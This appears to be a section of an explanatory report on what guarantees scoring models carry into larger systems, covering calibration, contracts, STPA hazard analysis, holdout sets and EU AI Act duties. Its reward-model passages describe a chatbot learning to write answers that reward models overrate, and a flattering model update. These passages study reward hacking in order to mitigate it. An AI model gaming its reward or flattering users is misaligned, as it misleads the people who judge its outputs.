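Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed checking only the differences that could change a decision. Let p be the forecast, δ(p) the action a consumer takes after seeing it, and ℓ the consumer's loss. If Y is the actual outcome and Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, decision calibration requires that

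average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p))

for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen set. A consumer in that set can then calculate its average loss in advance. It also can't do better by acting as if it had the costs of some other consumer in the set. If each consumer chooses among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed grows only moderately with the number of actions and outcomes.

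The team tested this on a skin-lesion model that was about 90% accurate. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much higher than the model's probabilities implied. After the correction, the actual and implied losses almost matched, and accuracy rose slightly. The benefits were smaller for an image model with 1,000 categories.

The guarantee from decision calibration holds for the hospital on average, not for each patient, and it covers only decisions based on the forecast alone. A doctor who also considers the patient's age needs something closer to multicalibration. A model that gives every patient the same average probabilities is also decision calibrated, although it is nearly useless.

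Omniprediction rules out such a model if better ones are available. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define it by comparing one general-purpose score with models built for each consumer. Let L be a family of loss functions and C a class of comparison models. A score f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L, there is a simple rule k that turns scores into actions so that

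average of ℓ(Y, k(f(X))) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(Y, c(X)) for any c in C, plus a small error.

The rule k depends on the consumer's losses but requires no new data. A hospital could therefore use one heart-risk score to decide both who should take aspirin and who needs an invasive examination, even though mistakes in the two decisions cause very different amounts of harm. It would do about as well as if it had trained a separate model from C for each decision.

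Gopalan and colleagues proved that a score multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for a broad family of convex losses, including squared error. C can contain functions that output numbers as well as yes-or-no groups. The result can fail for non-convex losses, but *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers these too. That theorem requires predictions to be calibrated overall and right on average for each of a suitable set of groups. It doesn't require calibration within each group.

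These results are strong evidence that a developer doesn't need to know every future use of a score. But whoever uses the score must know their own loss function, and that loss must depend on the outcome the score predicts. An omnipredictor is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best model in C, which may be poor.

### Contracts between parts

Software and control engineers have a more general method, the assume-guarantee contract. Each part's contract guarantees a property of its output, provided its inputs satisfy an assumption. Suppose a car's distance sensor is guaranteed to have an error of at most 1 meter if visibility is above 50 meters, and the braking system is guaranteed to stop the car in time if the distance error is at most 2 meters. The sensor's guarantee satisfies the brakes' assumption, so the car will stop in time whenever visibility is above 50 meters. Another team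 can replace the sensor without studying the brakes, as long as the new sensor meets the same contract.

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a general rule for two parts. Their combined guarantee is

(G₁ or not A₁) and (G₂ or not A₂),

which means that each part keeps its promise whenever its own assumption holds. Engineers then eliminate the quantities that pass only between the parts, such as the distance error, to get a contract for the whole system.

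Comparing guarantees with assumptions in this way could have exposed the mismatch between the Mars Polar Lander's legs and its software.

Learned models rarely have contracts this precise. Engineers often use them for tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognizing a pedestrian in an image, so nobody can state the guarantee exactly either. The assumption is just as hard to state, since a program can't easily check whether an input is "like those in the training data". A test result of 99% accuracy also doesn't show which 1% of inputs will fail.

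One response is to attach probabilities to contracts, as *ScenicProver* (2025) does for systems with learned parts. Suppose the sensor and the brakes each violate their contracts on at most 1% of trips. Failure rates add up like privacy losses, so at most 2% of trips involve a violation, even if the failures are related. But both rates must apply to the trips the finished car will make. If the company tested the sensor in summer and the car drives in winter, the 2% limit may not hold.

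*CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by giving a model a separate contract for each situation, such as rain or darkness, and updating the confidence in each as evidence arrives. It has so far tested only single components and leaves combining their contracts to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) more cautiously treats contracts for learned parts as records of assumptions and intended properties rather than formal guarantees. Even such records could prevent some accidents, for instance by specifying units and how a model reports an object it can't identify.

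A contract for what a model does is easier to write than one for what it understands. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a way to check the commands that a language-model agent sends to other software. In one example, the agent must keep refunds within an authorized limit, provided that another service supplies valid information about that limit. A program can check the refund amount without information about why the agent chose it.

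Meeting the contract may not achieve its purpose. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a recorded payment can be within budget even though the seller charged additional fees. Likewise, a refund can be within the limit but go to the wrong customer.

### When the data respond to the score

Differential privacy holds even against an adversary who knows the whole procedure and has unlimited computing power. The standard guarantees for scores are much more fragile, because they assume that future cases resemble past ones, that decisions don't change the outcomes, and that nobody searches for errors.

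Reserving a bed doesn't change whether a patient needs one, but preventive care does. Suppose the kidney clinic starts sending nurses to patients whose risk is above 20%, and the visits lower the kidney patients' risk from 30% to 10%. Their score is still 30%, so it is no longer calibrated. This is another case of performative prediction, and retraining would make the score swing back and forth like the traffic forecast for the bridge.

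Kim and Perdomo (2022) avoid this in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* by predicting the outcome under each possible decision, here 10% with a visit and 30% without. They proved that a developer can learn an omnipredictor of this kind, however strongly decisions affect outcomes. The proof requires data from randomly assigned decisions. A clinic could collect such data in a trial of nurse visits, but a court usually could not assign its decisions at random. The proof also does not cover cases where decisions change who applies or what applicants report about themselves.

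People or programs that search for a scoring model's errors cause a different problem. The halved scores in the example with 100 drafts are reliable only while the drafts come from the same source. If the chatbot learns in training to write drafts that the scoring model overrates, the top score becomes misleading again. Multicalibration may not prevent this, because scores can be right on average for a large group but badly wrong for a few of its members.

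Online methods relax the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. They make a prediction, learn the outcome and adjust before the next case. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) develops such methods for both properties, and *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends online omniprediction to more than two outcomes. Noarov and Roth use an online method whose guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, provided it receives valid ranges for the true probabilities.

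These methods limit the average error over a long series of cases, so an attacker who needs to succeed only once may still do so. The methods also require the outcome of each case, and a bank can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

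## Testing the whole system and assigning responsibility for it

Few guarantees about a scoring model carry over to the system around it, so an organization has to look for failures in the whole system as well as in the model, and it can start before it has built anything.

### Hazard analysis by STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on Leveson's view that accidents come from inadequate control, not only from broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and programs give commands and what information they get back. For each command, they look for unsafe control actions, which are cases where giving or withholding the command creates a hazard. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen and write requirements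 to prevent it.

Suppose a bank buys a fraud model from a supplier. The model scores each payment from 0 to 1, and a rule stops every payment above 0.9. The bank texts the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine, and an analyst then releases or cancels it. The supplier retrains the model on the bank's records, in which every cancelled payment counts as fraud.

The bank wants to prevent two losses: customers losing money to thieves, and customers being unable to pay for something urgent. It could add the loss of fairness or reputation, which *E-LENS* (2025) also counts. The matching hazards are a fraudulent payment leaving the bank and a genuine payment still being on hold when it is due. In the control structure, a manager sets the threshold, the rule stops payments and the analyst releases them. The diagram already shows a gap, because the bank doesn't learn that it stopped a genuine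 payment unless the customer replies.

STPA checks each command for four kinds of problem. For the command to stop a payment, they could look like this:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The model is down, and a thief's payment goes through without a score |
| Given when it does harm | The rule stops a genuine rent payment |
| Wrong time or order | The stop arrives after the money has left |
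| Wrong duration | A genuine payment stays on hold all weekend |

The model's accuracy mostly affects the second row and part of the first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors in timing and duration could be particularly hard to deal with, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds. At this bank, the rule acts within milliseconds, but the analysts work office hours.

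Suppose a tenant's landlord changes banks. On Friday at 6 p.m. the tenant sends the rent to the new account, and the payment scores 0.93 because it is large and the recipient is unfamiliar. The bank's text goes to an old phone number, and the analysts are away until Monday at 9 a.m., so the payment stays on hold for 63 hours. If an analyst still has no reply on Monday and cancels the payment, the model will later be trained to classify similar payments as fraud. A test of the model alone would count one false alarm, well within the error rate the supplier promised.

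Without changing the model, the bank could require an analyst to review every stopped payment within four hours, including at weekends, and forbid staff to record a payment as fraud without confirmation. It also has to decide how to handle payments when the model is down. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) recommends designs that stay safe when they fail, as an electrical fuse does. But holding every payment would stop people's rent and releasing every payment would help thieves, so the bank might hold only large payments to new recipients.

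There is little evidence on how much harm STPA prevents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for the effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote the published account also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

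*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labor-intensive and dependent on experts, which is why it is used mainly in industries such as aviation. STPA identifies worst cases but doesn't estimate how often they occur, so the bank would need data to decide which requirements are worth their cost. The analysis covers only what is in the diagram. If the loan department reads the fraud scores without telling anyone, the analysts will miss the hazards this creates.

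### Several reward models instead of one

Some measures change the score or the way a system uses it. A popular one for reward models is to train several and combine their scores, so that an answer can't succeed by exploiting a flaw in just one of them. Developers can take the average, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) showed that such ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation.

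Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several answers. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when the members differed only in their final training on comparisons. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. But even these more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same errors.

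Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors matter. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would. A hundred reduce it as much as 1.98 independent ones, and adding more never reduces it further than two independent models would.

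The error in the winning score also depends on how many answers the system searches. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance from the formula above. With σ = 1 and 100 answers, this limit is 3.03 for one reward model and 2.35 for five with a correlation of 0.5. If the developer then searches 10,000 answers, the limit returns to 3.03 even with infinitely many such reward models, so the extra searching can cancel the ensemble's benefit.

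Looking for disagreement between the reward models does not catch remaining errors that all the models share. If every model gives an answer 7, the answer may deserve 7, or it may deserve 4 and every model may have scored it 3 too high. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart. Developers need an outside measure of quality, but noise in a single outside measure looks exactly like another error that all the reward models share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors solve this problem, for example an exact check of the answer and a judge from a different model family.

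Ensembles also take more compute to run. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, in which the members share most of one network or developers average the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about the shared network, because its members have the same pretraining and are likely to share more errors.

A divergence budget or a cap on the number of answers limits how far a system can exploit the reward model's remaining errors, but it also limits real improvement. Developers can reduce those errors by collecting new ratings on the chatbot's current answers and retraining the reward model on them. The case for this is strong because, as Razin and colleagues found, a reward model trained only on other models' answers can be much less accurate on the chatbot's own. Also, when a search adapts to earlier scores, Afrin and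 Shihab's limit holds only if the errors still average zero after everything the search has already tried. New ratings don't help, however, when the problem is the raters' own preferences, because users who prefer flattery will favor it in the new ratings too.

### Leaving some cases out at random

When decisions based on a score change the outcomes it predicts, an organization can learn what would have happened without the score by not using it for a random group of cases. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies this method for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give women with a high score aspirin, which lowers their risk. A model retrained on the resulting records would underestimate the danger for similar women, who might then not get aspirin.

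A holdout set is a random group of women who get no score and whose doctors treat them by the usual standards. The next version of the score is trained only on data from this group. Women who were scored and went untreated can't replace this group, because their low scores are the reason they weren't treated.

The women in the holdout set are worse off because their doctors lack useful information. A smaller set harms fewer women but makes the score less accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that if the set's size is well chosen, the total harm grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for N patients. In a population 1,000 times as large, the total harm is 100 times as large, whereas the harm from a lasting error in the score would be 1,000 times as large. They argue that it can therefore be unethical not to have a holdout set. The proof assumes that the true risks keep drifting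 and that a more accurate score leads to better treatment, so it is less persuasive for a score that doctors mostly ignore.

The bank could use a similar method to check its stops. Suppose it stops 10,000 payments a month and counts 20% of them as mistakes because those customers replied. It releases 200 stopped payments at random and finds that 120 were genuine. About 60% of the stops are therefore mistakes, give or take 7 percentage points, and most of the affected customers never replied. If the 80 fraudulent payments average $150 and the bank refunds the victims, the test costs it $12,000.

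The method is harder to use when the outcome is rare, because a small group may contain no cases. It can also miss effects that spread between people. For example, a social network user whose feed is not ranked still sees posts by people who write to rank highly. Random release is usually unacceptable where a wrong release could lead to someone's death.

### Trials, releases and registers

The most direct way to test a whole system is to randomly assign people to be handled with or without it and measure what happens to them. The bank would compare customers with and without the new procedure on money lost to fraud, late rent and time spent on the phone. The Swedish mammography trial did this when it counted cancers found and missed instead of measuring the software's accuracy. Even with roughly 106,000 women, the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason fewer cancers were missed.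 A trial this size suits a national screening program, but a company that updates its model every month can't repeat it for each update.

Staged release is more practical for frequent updates. An organization first runs the new model silently, as the Mass General Brigham hospitals did with the sepsis alarm, and compares its output with what happens. It then uses the model for a small group of people and extends it to everyone only if the results are good, judged by a measure that the model was not trained to satisfy. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

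Staged release also depends on being able to return to the old system. Restoring the old model doesn't undo what the new one has already done, and the new one's outputs may remain in the training data, as ChatGPT's references to goblins did. An organization that wants this option therefore has to keep the old training data and thresholds as well as the old model.

Neither measure protects systems that read the score from a shared file or log without its owners' knowledge, which Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers. One remedy comes from banking. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and another US regulator, advises banks to keep an inventory of their models that lists each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, actual use and any restrictions on that use. The inventory goes out of date if it relies on people remembering to fill in a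 form. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access, so that the loan department would have to ask before reading the fraud score.

With a register, the owners of a score can retest its consumers before changing the score. They run both versions on the same cases and count how many of each consumer's decisions would change. Suppose the old fraud model stops 1,000 of 100,000 payments and the new one stops 800. The total falls by 200, but the new model might release 400 payments that the old one stopped and stop 200 that it released, which leaves 600 payments to investigate. If a consumer is a model that learns from the score, the consumer's owners also have to retrain it and test it again, because the self-defeating improvements that Wu and colleagues found appeared only after retraining.

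### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. When a scoring model is part of a larger system, it can be unclear whether the model itself counts as high-risk.

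According to the text of *Article 6* on the European Commission's website, a system in one of the listed areas escapes the high-risk category if it does only one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
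- prepare for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate someone's health, reliability, finances or similar traits. Most risk scores about people involve such profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close several ways around the rule. Sorting school applications by grade level counts as a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them does not. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself make a system exempt. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the authorities would treat them as one system, even if some would be exempt alone. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring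 system into a résumé reader, a scorer and a sorter. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

The bank's fraud model would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Under the draft guidelines, the exception applies if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, even if a lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. The lender's own credit system would still be high-risk, and the maker of the fraud model would be one of that system's suppliers.

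*Article 25* of the EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

A company also takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

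These rules leave much to negotiation. A small lender may struggle to get a large supplier to promise to warn it before each change to a score. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. The fraud model's supplier might buy data on customers' phones from another company, which would put the lender two contracts away from the source of any errors in that data.

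None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as credit and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, lawmakers rejected a proposal to drop the registration requirement for exempt systems but simplified the procedure.

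The amendment also clarifies a grace period. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. If the design changes significantly, the system must meet all of them. This spares companies from redoing finished work but also gives them a reason not to fix a known weakness.

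### When everyone met their own standard

In the late-rent example, the supplier delivered the accuracy it had promised, and the bank used the score as the contract allowed. Each can point to its own test, but neither test covered the 63 hours.

Courts have begun to limit this defense. The SCHUFA ruling made the producer of a score answerable for an automated decision when its customer draws strongly on the score. In the United States, Judge Rita Lin let Derek Mobley's case against Workday proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software, as the complaint described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria. She decided only that the claim could go ahead, not how a court should divide responsibility between Workday and an employer.

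There are good reasons to put duties on component suppliers. Only the supplier knows which label a model was trained on and where it failed in testing, and it may treat both as trade secrets. One supplier's mistake can also reach hundreds of customers, each of which sees too few cases to notice it. It takes less work for the supplier to correct a label once than for every hospital to discover that its "need" score predicts cost.

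Suppliers object that they can't control how others use their products. The right threshold for a fraud model depends on what a false alarm does to people, which the bank knows and the supplier doesn't. The maker of a general text classifier can't test it in every pipeline that might include it. Heavy duties on suppliers could also drive out small ones, or lead suppliers to forbid high-risk uses in their terms while doing little to prevent those uses. And a bank that receives a certificate with its fraud model may test its own procedure less carefully.

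These objections are convincing reasons not to make suppliers answer for every outcome, but they don't rule out duties about what only suppliers know. A supplier can disclose its label, its test population and its known failures, and warn customers before it changes a score, without knowing how any of them will use it. Whoever combines the parts is best placed to answer for the results, because nobody else can see the threshold, the staffing and the complaints together. In the rent example, the supplier should have to tell the bank that payments to new recipients cause many false alarms, and the bank should have to explain why nobody was there to release those payments until Monday.
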